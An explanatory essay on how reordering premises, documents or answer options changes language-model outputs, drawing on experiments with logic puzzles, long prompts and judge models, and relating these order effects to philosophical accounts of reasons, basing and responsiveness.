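# Premise order, position and recency effects in language models, and what they show about reasons

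## Premises, reasons and three kinds of reordering

An order effect is a change in a language model's output that comes from rearranging the parts of the prompt while their wording stays the same. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it receives. People use such models to draw conclusions from documents, to check arguments and to choose between proposals. In these uses the prompt contains premises: statements from which the model is to draw a conclusion. Logic attaches no weight to the order of premises, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, illustrate with three lines:

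1. If A then B.
2. If B then C.
3. A is true.

C follows, and it still follows if the third line comes first or the two rules are swapped. But suppose a model concludes C from one order and answers "C cannot be proved" to another. When the model concluded C, the line "A is true" was in the prompt, supported the conclusion and very probably helped produce it. Was that line the model's reason for concluding C, or only one of several causes, along with where it happened to appear?

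### Three ways to reorder a prompt

Shuffling premises is the manipulation closest to the example. Chen and colleagues wrote logic puzzles in invented words ("If fum, then wozz"), so that a model could rely only on the rules it was given. GPT-4-turbo proved that Alice is wozz when the rules followed the order of the proof. When the same rules were shuffled, it wrote that no such conclusion was possible. In the worst cases, reordering reduced the accuracy of the models of that time, which also included GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro, by more than 30 percent. The effect persists in newer models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compared two orders of the same clauses for four models and found significant differences in accuracy on every family of problems. On one family, accuracy was higher with the shuffled order, apparently because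 the original order grouped related clauses into runs that suggested a wrong structure early on.

Moving evidence within a long prompt keeps the evidence intact and changes only how much other text comes before and after it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school arithmetic problems in prompts of about 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A Qwen model solved 94 percent of the problems when they were at the end and none when they were in the middle, while a MiMo model fell from 96 percent to 8 percent. When a copy was placed in both positions, Qwen's score recovered to 84 percent and MiMo's to 96 percent, so the length of the prompt alone cannot explain the drops. These cases are extreme; on science questions in prompts of about 8,000 tokens, all nine models did worse in the middle, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

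In that experiment, the whole problem moved, including the question. The effect of position is smaller when the question stays at the end and only the document with the answer moves. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a document with the answer in five different positions among twenty documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. A model that has trouble using text in the middle of a long prompt may still be using it, a point that *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) makes against simply cutting the middle out.

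Primacy means that what comes first in the input has more influence, and recency means that what comes last does. Both can occur together. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested an encoder, a model that classifies a text instead of continuing it, on evidence placed among 800 tokens of office boilerplate. Accuracy was 62 percent with the evidence first, 51 percent with it last and 42 percent with it in the middle.

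Swapping options matters most for judge models, which are language models used to pick the best of two or more answers. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published machine learning paper and a copy with a methodological flaw planted in it, usually by changing about 2 percent of the text. Each model had to pick the sounder design twice, once with the original first and once with it second. A flip occurs when a model gives different verdicts on the same pair in the two orders, and both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs that a model gets right both times. Guessing would score 25 percent on that measure, compared with 50 percent if each presentation were counted separately.

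Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs. A flip, where the model is right in only one order, counts as half correct on the first measure, so the 23-point gap implies that about 46 percent of pairs flipped. The more recent Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9 percent of pairs. The study's design pushes the flip rate up, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders and mostly ran each prompt once, so some flips may be due to chance. But chance alone would not favor either order, and when a model was right in just one, it was often the order with the original first. This is a position bias, a systematic advantage for whatever appears at a given place in the prompt.

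### Order invariance

A model is order invariant if it gives the same answer under every ordering that leaves the task unchanged. In notation close to that of Li and colleagues, let q be the question, let s1 to sK be the parts that can move (premises, documents or options), and let f be the model's answer. A permutation π is a rule for rearranging the K parts. Order invariance then means

f(q, s1, …, sK) = f(q, sπ(1), …, sπ(K)) for every permutation π that leaves the task unchanged.

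Three premises can be ordered in six ways, so the model must give the same answer to all six prompts. Ten premises have more than 3.6 million orderings, which is why experimenters test only a sample. When the reordered parts are answer options, "same answer" means the same content, not the same label. If the sound design moves from place A to place B, the letter in the answer has to change with it. The definition also assumes that the model gives one answer to each prompt, but most models choose each token partly at random, so two runs of an identical prompt can give different answers. Both Chen's and Li's groups therefore set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero.

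Li and colleagues ask for something weaker, namely that average accuracy over a set of questions stay about the same when the order changes. A model can meet that standard even if reordering changes whether it gets each question right. If it answers one of two questions correctly only in the first order and the other only in the second, its accuracy is 50 percent both times. To catch such cases, *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures average accuracy and also counts how many predictions stay the same and how many questions are answered correctly under all permutations. The two counts differ because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

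The definition does not refer to the model's inner states. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 different orders, to 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). The models that answered more accurately also kept the different orders more distinct in their internal representations. The rank correlation was 0.86 in the simplest setting and 0.62 in the one with the longest chains. The second correlation became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size. These are correlations in small models, but they show that a model can reason well and still distinguish between orders internally.

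The requirement that the task stay unchanged rules out some reorderings. Chen and colleagues also reordered school arithmetic problems, and they first had to discard those in which the order of the sentences gives the order of events. In one problem they kept, Thomas withdraws 1,000 dollars in twenties, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into fives. When the sentence about the loss came near the end, one model subtracted the ten bills last and answered 290. The words "while getting home" still show when he lost the bills, so the right answer is still 240, though a hurried person might well make the same mistake.

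*Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) gives an example in which reordering can change the task. Three reports describe a storm that grows from a depression to a threat, after which a port restricts ship movements. The restriction looks justified when the reports are read in that order and premature when they are read in reverse. The paper gives the hour of each report, so a careful reader could restore the sequence. Without the hours, only the order of the reports would show what came first, and reordering them would change the task.

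### Causes and reasons

The vocabulary for discussing reasons comes from philosophers who wrote about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason using the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has betrayed him. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action, and Othello has no such reason to kill her. His motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which he acts, is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason for the killing is the fact that he *believes* her unfaithful. Beliefs have motivating reasons too. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses this relation to distinguish the good reasons that help to justify a person's belief from those that the person merely possesses.

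In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued influentially that a reason someone has is the reason for which he acts only if it causes him to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains the argument with the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and goes to Gus the barber. Larry also wants a cream soda, and believes that Gus sells it. Either wish would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. On Davidson's account, the difference is that the wish for a haircut caused him to go.

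Ten years later Davidson himself showed that causing an action is not enough to make something the reason for it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They have caused what they support, but he did not let go *for* that reason, because he never chose to let go. The philosopher Bill Brewer, who retells the story, calls the reason-giving relation "causally irrelevant". Any equally upsetting thought could have loosened the climber's grip, even one that favoured holding on. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a consideration causes the output it supports, but not in the way a reason does.

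The same thing happens with beliefs. Alvin Plantinga imagines someone who suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia is a cause of his belief about the leg, but not part of his evidence for it. Philosophers still dispute how to tell deviant causal routes from proper ones, and some do not put causation at the centre of basing at all. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists accounts on which basing depends instead on whether the reason seems to the person a good one, whether the person would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason, or what the person would say in the belief's defence. None of these philosophers applies the accounts to language models, but if we do, the first calls for asking the model how strongly the premise supports the conclusion, the second for deleting the premise and running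 the prompt again, and the third for reading the justification that the model writes.

The climber's lesson also shows why an order effect is hard to interpret. Take three premises, with the fact first: A is true; if A then B; if B then C. Imagine a crude program that always answers with the last capital letter in the prompt. It answers C. The rule "if B then C" helps to support that answer, but it caused the answer only by supplying the letter. A second program reads once from left to right and keeps a list of what it has established. It enters A, then uses the first rule to add B and the second to add C. Here the premises seem to lead to the answer in the way reasons should. If the lines are reversed, both programs fail. The first answers A, which is now the last letter, and the second reads each rule before it has established the fact needed to apply it. Both programs show the same order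 effect, but the case for calling "A is true" a reason is much stronger for the second.

### How a language model reads a prompt

Real models work differently from both of these programs. A model first cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, which it then revises in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes from their current lists. Most language models apply a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Because attention matches tokens by content, models usually also have a position encoding, a numerical signal of where tokens stand or how far apart they are. The model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can therefore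 write out reasoning before it answers, and each word it writes can influence later ones.

If "if B then C" opens the prompt, the model has to process that rule before it has read that A is true. The answer comes after all three lines, so the mask doesn't block access to any premise at that point. But the order changes how much context was available when the model processed each premise. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested a simple remedy, sending the whole prompt twice so that the model can use the full text when it processes each token of the second copy. They tried it in early 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without written reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none, while padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. When the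 models reasoned step by step, the advantage nearly vanished (5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, since written reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. Training and position encoding, as well as the mask, affect which positions models favour.

### Four views

The puzzle about the three lines has four main answers. The first is that a conclusion that changes with the order was not based on the premise, because the premise supports that conclusion equally well from any position. The second is that a favourable position is an enabling condition, as light is for reading: it must hold for a reason to have its effect, but it is not itself a reason. On this view, order affects whether the model gets access to a premise, but not the premise's role after that. The third is that order carries information of its own, or that sensitivity to order is part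 of ordinary reasoning. Its defenders can cite human reasoners, who also respond differently to reordered premises, as *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes. The fourth is that whether the premise was a reason depends on the causal route from premise to conclusion. Two models with the same order effect may therefore differ in whether the premise was a reason, and only experiments on the route itself can distinguish them.

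## The view that a conclusion which changes with order was not based on the premise

The first view starts from the model that concludes C from one order of the three lines but not from another. The case against calling "A is true" its reason for concluding C has five steps:

1. The position of a line in the prompt is no reason to accept or reject C.
2. Position settled which answer the model gave, since the lines were the same both times and only their order changed.
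3. So something that is not a reason settled which answer the model gave.
4. If something that is not a reason settles which conclusion a model draws, the model does not base that conclusion on the premise.
5. So the model did not base C on "A is true". If it cites that line afterwards, it is rationalizing: the line supports the conclusion but is not why the model drew it.

Position is logically irrelevant here, and running both prompts shows that it made a difference. Step 4 is doubtful because deleting "A is true" would presumably also stop the model from concluding C, so the premise made a difference too. It is unclear why the influence of position should cancel that of the premise.

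### When an unrecognized cause defeats agency

The philosopher John Doris (2018) discusses order effects in people in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, a summary of his 2015 book. Candidates at the top of a ballot may gain several percentage points in vote share, yet hardly anyone would defend a vote by saying that the candidate's name came first. Doris imagines an undecided voter who picks "Candidate Creepy" to make the country great again. Convincing evidence then shows that Creepy's place at the top tipped the decision, and that the voter would have chosen the rival with a different ballot. The voter thought he was responding to the case for Creepy, but the ballot order decided his vote, and he would never offer that as part of the case.

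Doris calls such a cause a defeater. A defeater is present when someone would not recognize the psychological causes of her thought or action as reasons for it, if she were aware of them at the time. She is then not exercising morally responsible agency, the kind of self-direction for which people can deserve praise or blame. Giving in to temptation usually doesn't involve a defeater. Someone who eats a doughnut against his better judgment still acts on something he counts as a reason, namely that doughnuts taste good. The ballot order, however, bypasses the voter's judgment rather than overpowering it.

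Doris writes about people, and applying his condition to a model raises two problems. The first is that it is disputed whether a model recognizes anything as a reason. This matters little here, because position has no bearing on whether C follows, whatever the model would say about it. The harder problem is that Doris's condition concerns whether a person is responsible for a judgment, while the puzzle about the model concerns what its conclusion is based on. The voter might deserve no credit for his vote and still have cast it partly because of Creepy's promises. To support step 4, one would have to add that whatever defeats agency also breaks the link between a conclusion and its premise.

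Doris also sets out a broader argument for scepticism about agency. Ballot studies compare vote shares, so they show that order changed some votes but not which ones. The sceptic argues that unless we can rule out a defeater in a particular case, we are not justified in treating that case as an exercise of agency. The small size of many of these effects does not answer the sceptic, because a small effect can still decide some cases. Doris points out that the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding heart attacks is only 0.02, yet aspirin saves some lives.

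*A debunker's dilemma*, a commentary on Doris, distinguishes this kind of scepticism, which needs only the possibility of a defeater, from an argument that arbitrary factors actually influence our choices. It reads Doris as making the second argument, because he relies so heavily on experiments. Doris rejects scepticism by giving up the requirement that people know why they act, and he counts behaviour as their own when it expresses their values.

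### The shoppers and the stockings

The best-known evidence that people rationalize choices influenced by position was published by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. A companion study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found an advantage for the right. The researchers discovered the effect by accident while trying to influence choices through the smell of the garments.

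Wilson and Nisbett published the breakdown for the stockings a year later, and Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report it in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent from left to right. On those figures, people chose the rightmost stockings a little over three times as often as the leftmost.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) question what the denials show, developing an objection that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. The shoppers examined the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. She has compared quality at every step, so she is right to cite quality and to deny that position determined her choice. Position affected only the order in which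 she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday, but does not choose it because of the day.

The proposed rule explains the direction of the bias, but if every shopper had followed it, all of them would have chosen the right-most pair, and only 40 percent did. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask people whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so their data cannot confirm or exclude the rule.

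Later results suggest that position can affect choices in more than one way. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found a preference for the right-most item only in a specific spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to pick items from the shelves of a mock shop with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62 percent of their items from the right-most row, and those using their left took 63 percent from the left-most. Ease of reach explains this better than any comparison of quality. If a shopper then praised the quality of what she had taken, she would be rationalizing in the sense of step 5.

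The philosopher Sandis describes an intermediate case. Professor Moody believes that he grades essays purely on merit, but his moods affect what he counts as merit. When he says that an essay is stylish, he is reporting a consideration that guided his grade, but he does not know why the essay struck him as stylish.

The parallel between the stockings and the logic puzzle is also weakened by a difference in the reasons cited. No pair of stockings was better than the others, so better quality could not have been a good reason for choosing any of them. "A is true" does support C, so a model that cites it is citing a good reason. The experiment shows that people sometimes cite reasons that do not exist, but not that a good reason had no influence on a conclusion just because position also influenced it. A closer parallel would be a judge model that gives reasons for opposite verdicts when the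 options swap places.

### People show order effects too

If a conclusion that changes with the order of its premises is not based on them, then many human judgments are not based on their premises either, including those of experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers on familiar moral puzzles. In one, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway vehicle onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the vehicle's path. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of the comparison groups.

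Order also appeared to influence which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them, which would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who saw side-effect cases like Switch first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw cases like Push first. This looks like rationalization, where order influences people's judgments and they then adopt a principle that fits those judgments.

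Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 24 percent rated Push and Switch as equally bad or good when Switch came first, and 45 percent when Push came first. The effect was no smaller among philosophers, even those who claimed expertise on these puzzles or said they already had stable opinions about them. Making half the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, with instructions to consider other versions of the case, did not reduce the effect either. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share rating the two cases alike rose from 26 percent when Switch came first to 56 percent when Push came first, although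 the difference between them and other philosophers was not statistically significant.

But the shift in principles did not recur. This time 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. The evidence that order affects experts' judgments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that experts then rationalize those judgments. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects.

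These experiments changed the order of whole cases, so someone who had just read Push could compare Switch with it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether some such effects are rational. But people are also sensitive to the order of premises in plain deductions, so the objection does not depend on moral puzzles. Few would conclude from these effects that ethicists never judge a case for a reason, so either step 4 is false or it applies to fewer conclusions than it first seems to.

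### Does the defeat hold case by case?

A defender of the argument can take the second option and say that order shows a conclusion was not based on the premise only if a different order would have changed that conclusion. A voter who would have chosen Creepy from any place on the ballot still bases the vote on Creepy's promises, even if other people's votes depended on the ballot order.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives a definition that fits this reply. A belief is "determined by a frame" if the person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the wording or order been different. She estimates how often this happens from the difference between two groups. In one experiment, people judged whether lying to a buyer about a defective car is worse when the buyer is a friend than when the buyer is a stranger. In one order 88 percent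 said yes, and in the other 66 percent did, so she estimates a 22 percent chance that order determined a given person's answer. Across the published studies that found an effect of order or wording, she calculates that on average about 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same, with figures for individual judgments ranging from 60 to 96 percent.

Comparing separate groups can miss flips. Let x be the share of people who would say yes only in the first order, and y the share who would say yes only in the second. The groups then differ by x − y, but the share of people whose answers flip is x + y. These are equal only if everyone who flips does so in the same direction. When 24 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other rate Push and Switch alike, the share of flips could be anywhere from 21 to 69 percent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within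 subjects* that comparing separate groups cannot give an accurate estimate. They tested the same people under different framings and found stronger evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Reordering can also weaken a verdict without changing it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) raises this problem for moral intuitions. The equivalent for a model would be a new order that lowers the probability of answering C from 95 to 55 percent, with C still the most likely answer.

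Models are easier to test than voters, because the same model can receive both orders with no memory of the first. Ebadian and colleagues' scores for Opus 4.6 imply that about a third of its correct verdicts on flawed experiment designs would have become wrong after a swap. Someone who has seen only one order cannot tell whether a given verdict is among that third, and so is in the same position as Doris's sceptic. Testing the model with the order swapped removes this doubt, except where a verdict flips by chance.

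So the case-by-case reply is testable, and in many experiments it still counts most conclusions as based on the premises. But it is harder to defend when there are more than two orders. Suppose a model reaches C from every ordering of ten premises except one. On a strict reading, the model never based C on the premises, even in the millions of orderings where it reached C, because it would have answered differently in the remaining one. A defender could require only that such changes be rare. Demaree-Cotton can set a threshold of this kind because she is asking whether beliefs are reliable enough to be justified, and reliability comes in degrees. It is less clear why the number of failures under other orders should decide what this particular conclusion was based on.

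The difficulty is sharper if we compare the earlier program, which reads the three lines once and lists what it has established, with a second program that works the same way but rereads the lines until it can add nothing more. When "A is true" comes first, both programs reach C by the same steps. When the lines are reversed, only the second program reaches it. The case-by-case reply therefore implies that only the second program based C on the premises, even when "A is true" came first.

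A defender might answer that basing depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances, such as whether a person would give up the belief if they lost the reason. But that test requires removing the premise, not just moving it as the argument from order effects does. If "A is true" is deleted, neither program concludes C.

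## The view that order affects access to a premise, not its role as a reason

On the second view, both programs based C on the premises when "A is true" came first, because they reached C from the same lines by the same steps. Reversing the lines only stops the program that reads once from going back to the rules when it needs them.

The argument for this view starts from the requirement, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a consideration can motivate someone only if she has "epistemic contact" with it. Most accounts require at least that she believe it, and some that she know it. Suppose someone leaves for an appointment because a stopped clock shows five, and it happens to be five. Philosophers who require knowledge say that the time did not guide her and that she was merely lucky.

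If we apply the requirement to models, a premise can be a model's reason only if its information reaches the computation that produces the answer, and the premise's position affects whether it does. The Qwen model that failed on arithmetic problems only when they were in the middle of a long prompt could presumably still do arithmetic. It resembles a detective who names the culprit because of a letter she found in the top drawer, but who would have missed the letter in the bottom drawer. The letter was her reason, even though its location determined which conclusion she reached. If that is right, step 4 of the argument from order effects is false, because something that is not a reason can determine which conclusion is drawn without displacing the reason.

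### Reasons and enabling conditions

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy drew the distinction that this view needs in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His main example, which Vorobej (2012) examines in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, runs roughly as follows:

1. I promised to do it.
2. Nobody forced me to promise.
3. Keeping the promise is within my power.
4. No stronger reason counts against keeping it.
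5. So I ought to do it.

Only the promise counts in favour of the action. Being able to do something is no reason to do it, but the promise would give me no reason to act if I were unable to keep it or if someone had forced me to make it. Lines 2 and 3 are therefore enabling conditions. Line 4 is different, because a promise is still a reason to act when a greater reason opposes it.

Reasons for belief depend on other conditions too. Dancy's entry on *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of something that looks red, which is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

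A premise's position is not quite an enabling condition in this sense, because "A is true" supports C equally well from any line, whereas force destroys the support that a promise gives. Dancy's second use of the idea fits better. Suppose John calls the fire department because he believes that his house is on fire. *Dancy on Acting for the Right Reason* (Lord 2008) explains that Dancy takes John's reason to be what he believes, and treats the fact that he believes it as an enabling condition. A good position would work one step earlier, by helping the model take up the premise so that it can influence the conclusion.

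Vorobej doubts that enabling conditions are a separate category. He argues that each of Dancy's examples is either a reason itself or a "supplement", a premise that is irrelevant alone but strengthens the support that another premise gives. For instance, my being able to keep a promise rules out one way the case for keeping it could fail. Even if Vorobej is right, his objection does not apply to position, because moving "A is true" to the top of the prompt does not strengthen its support for C.

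A more serious difficulty is that we can call a position enabling only if we already know that the premise functioned as a reason. The program that answers with the last capital letter needs "if B then C" to come last in order to answer C. That position lets the premise produce the answer, but not by functioning as a reason. Dancy's distinction allows for the second view but doesn't show that any actual model fits it.

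### Receptivity and reactivity

In 1998, as part of a theory of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered the question of how often someone can fail to respond to reasons and still count as responsive to them. They separate receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on the reasons one recognizes. Requiring a response every time would be too strict, but requiring only one would be too lax. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates the laxer requirement's problem with a shoplifter who meets it but still does not seem responsible.

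Their compromise is moderate responsiveness, which Coates and Swenson (2012) set out in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*. It depends on how the kind of process that led to the action, such as the person's deliberation, would operate in other circumstances. The person must recognize reasons in an understandable pattern across those circumstances, but needs to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one of them. Eric fails the first requirement if he counts a price of 1,000 dollars as a reason not to buy a football ticket, but not a price of 1,001 or 5,000 dollars. Marcia meets both requirements. She is depressed and stays on the couch instead of collecting a friend from the airport, although she knows her promise is a sufficient reason to go. She would still get up if her apartment caught fire, so her deliberation is moderately responsive.

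Some philosophers find the second requirement too weak. Coates and Swenson report Michael McKenna's proposal that the person should react in more than one scenario. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that reactivity is not a single capacity, which would make it risky to infer from one success that a person could react to other kinds of reason.

Applied to models, the theory offers a way around the problem of the ten premises. A model that reaches C from every ordering except one could still be responsive to the premises, because responsiveness is a property of a process across many circumstances and allows for some failures. But the theory is most tolerant of failures like Marcia's, where someone recognizes a reason and does not act on it. A model that misses a premise has failed to recognize it, and Fischer and Ravizza require recognition to follow a regular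 pattern. A model that takes account of a premise when it comes first but not when it comes second seems too similar to Eric to meet that requirement easily.

A defender of this view can reply that Eric has seen the price, whereas the model may never have accessed the premise. Someone who overlooks a price tag can still understand why prices matter. The reply works only if accessing a premise is separate from reasoning with it. In a language model the same layers do both, so the defender needs evidence that the two are separate.

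### Competence and performance

Psychologists face a similar problem when an infant or an animal fails a test. They distinguish competence, what the subject knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply it to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows the past tense. Infants' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

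Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction so that it doesn't require a model to have knowledge. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour matches that standard. They call anything outside the competence that degrades performance an auxiliary factor. One kind is a missing enabler. For example, an animal that recognizes itself in a mirror may still fail to remove a mark it sees on itself because it doesn't care about the mark. Another kind is too little room for computation, as when a student fails a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. Models also often improve when they can write out their reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and context length among the factors that can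 affect performance. A premise's position would be another such factor.

Unequal test conditions can make a model look less competent than it is. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects to distant verbs in nested sentences. The people got instructions, training and feedback, and the models got none. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise questions whether it is fair to count models' errors when assessing their competence but disregard people's. If an ethicist can judge for reasons even when her verdict shifts with the order of the cases, a similar shift in a model's answer does not by itself show that the model cannot.

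However, competence is a general capacity, and the puzzle about the three lines concerns one conclusion. A model might be able to derive C from the premises but still reach C by a shortcut in this prompt, just as a student who knows the material can copy her neighbour's answer. The distinction stops us from inferring incapacity from failure in one order, but it does not establish that the model used its capacity when it succeeded in another.

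### What the view predicts

The view is testable if researchers measure access separately from the conclusion, for instance by asking the model to report a premise while leaving everything in place. The first prediction is that once the model has found the premise, its position should matter little. Let r(p) be the share of problems in which the model finds the premise at position p, a its accuracy when it has found the premise, and b its accuracy when it has not. Then

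accuracy at p = r(p) × a + (1 − r(p)) × b.

Let r(p) be the rate at which a model finds a premise at position p, and let a and b be its accuracy when it does and doesn't find the premise. If position affects only access, a and b are the same at every position, and the gap in accuracy between positions p and q is (r(p) − r(q)) × (a − b). Suppose a model finds the premise 90 percent of the time at the end and 60 percent in the middle, and is right 80 percent of the time when it finds it and 40 percent when it doesn't. The gap should then be 12 percentage points. A gap of 30 points would mean that position affected more than access. The comparison has to use the same problems in both positions, because problems whose premises a model can find even in the middle may be easier. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six open models in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window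 Limits* and found that successful retrieval removed much, but not all, of the effect of position.

The second prediction is that repeating or restating the premises should restore the conclusion, as Leviathan and colleagues' gains from repeating whole prompts suggest. The two programs that fail on the reversed lines show why this test is informative. If the reversed prompt appears three times in a row, the program that keeps a list adds A in the first copy, B in the second and C in the third, while the program that answers with the last letter still answers A. But if only "if B then C" is repeated at the end, the last-letter program answers C because that line now comes last. Recovery therefore supports the view only when the repetition does not also move a premise into a favoured position.

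The third prediction is that a model that cannot access a premise will proceed as if it were absent, by answering that C cannot be proved, asking for the missing fact or guessing. It should not misapply the premise. Yet the model that subtracted Thomas's ten lost bills at the end of the calculation seems to have done so, since it used the number of bills at the wrong point.

### Whether lack of access can excuse any failure

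A defender of the view could say that this model had access to the ten bills, but not to the words "while getting home", which show when Thomas lost them. One objection is that a defender could explain away any failure like this. Whenever a model fails, something that would have led to the right answer had no effect, and the defender can always call it inaccessible.

Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute that shows the danger of explaining away a model's failures. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting letters, which models do badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. This reply would be an empty excuse if it couldn't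 be tested, but it can be, because it implies that models should do better when they have a reliable way to count.

Firestone gives examples in which removing an obstacle did not reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone finds that limits on visual input, available answers and choice of task do not explain the difference from people.

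Millière and Rathkopf also propose that a failure is auxiliary, and so excusable, if its cause lies in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. This criterion is hard to apply to order effects, because a model may have to look up a premise again at every step of an inference. If the operation that fetches "if A then B" also helps to derive B, a fault in that operation is a fault in both access and reasoning.

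The view would be hard to defend if a model could report every premise correctly in both orders but reached C in only one of them, or if the failure persisted after several full repetitions of the premises, with ample room for written reasoning. Errors of misuse would count against it if they were more common in one order than in another; if they were equally common in every order, they would indicate weak reasoning unrelated to position. A judge model that correctly described the planted flaw in both orders but changed its verdict when the options were swapped could be an even clearer counterexample. Even then, the view might hold for long prompts, where a model can easily overlook a premise among thousands of other words.

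## The view that order carries information or belongs to ordinary reasoning

On the third view, order can have a proper role in reaching a conclusion. The first two views both assume that it has none, and disagree only about how much harm it does. The third view combines two separate claims. One is that order often carries information, so a reader who uses it is responding to a reason. The other is that ordinary reasoning takes premises one at a time, so it produces some order effects even when the order is uninformative.

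### When order is part of the message

In his lecture "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice listed "be orderly" among the maxims that people expect each other to follow when they talk. "Maria quarrelled with her boss and resigned" is logically equivalent to "Maria resigned and quarrelled with her boss". But most hearers would take the first to mean that the quarrel led to the resignation, because they assume that the speaker is telling events in sequence. Grice also held that a speaker can cancel such inferences, for instance by adding "though not in that order".

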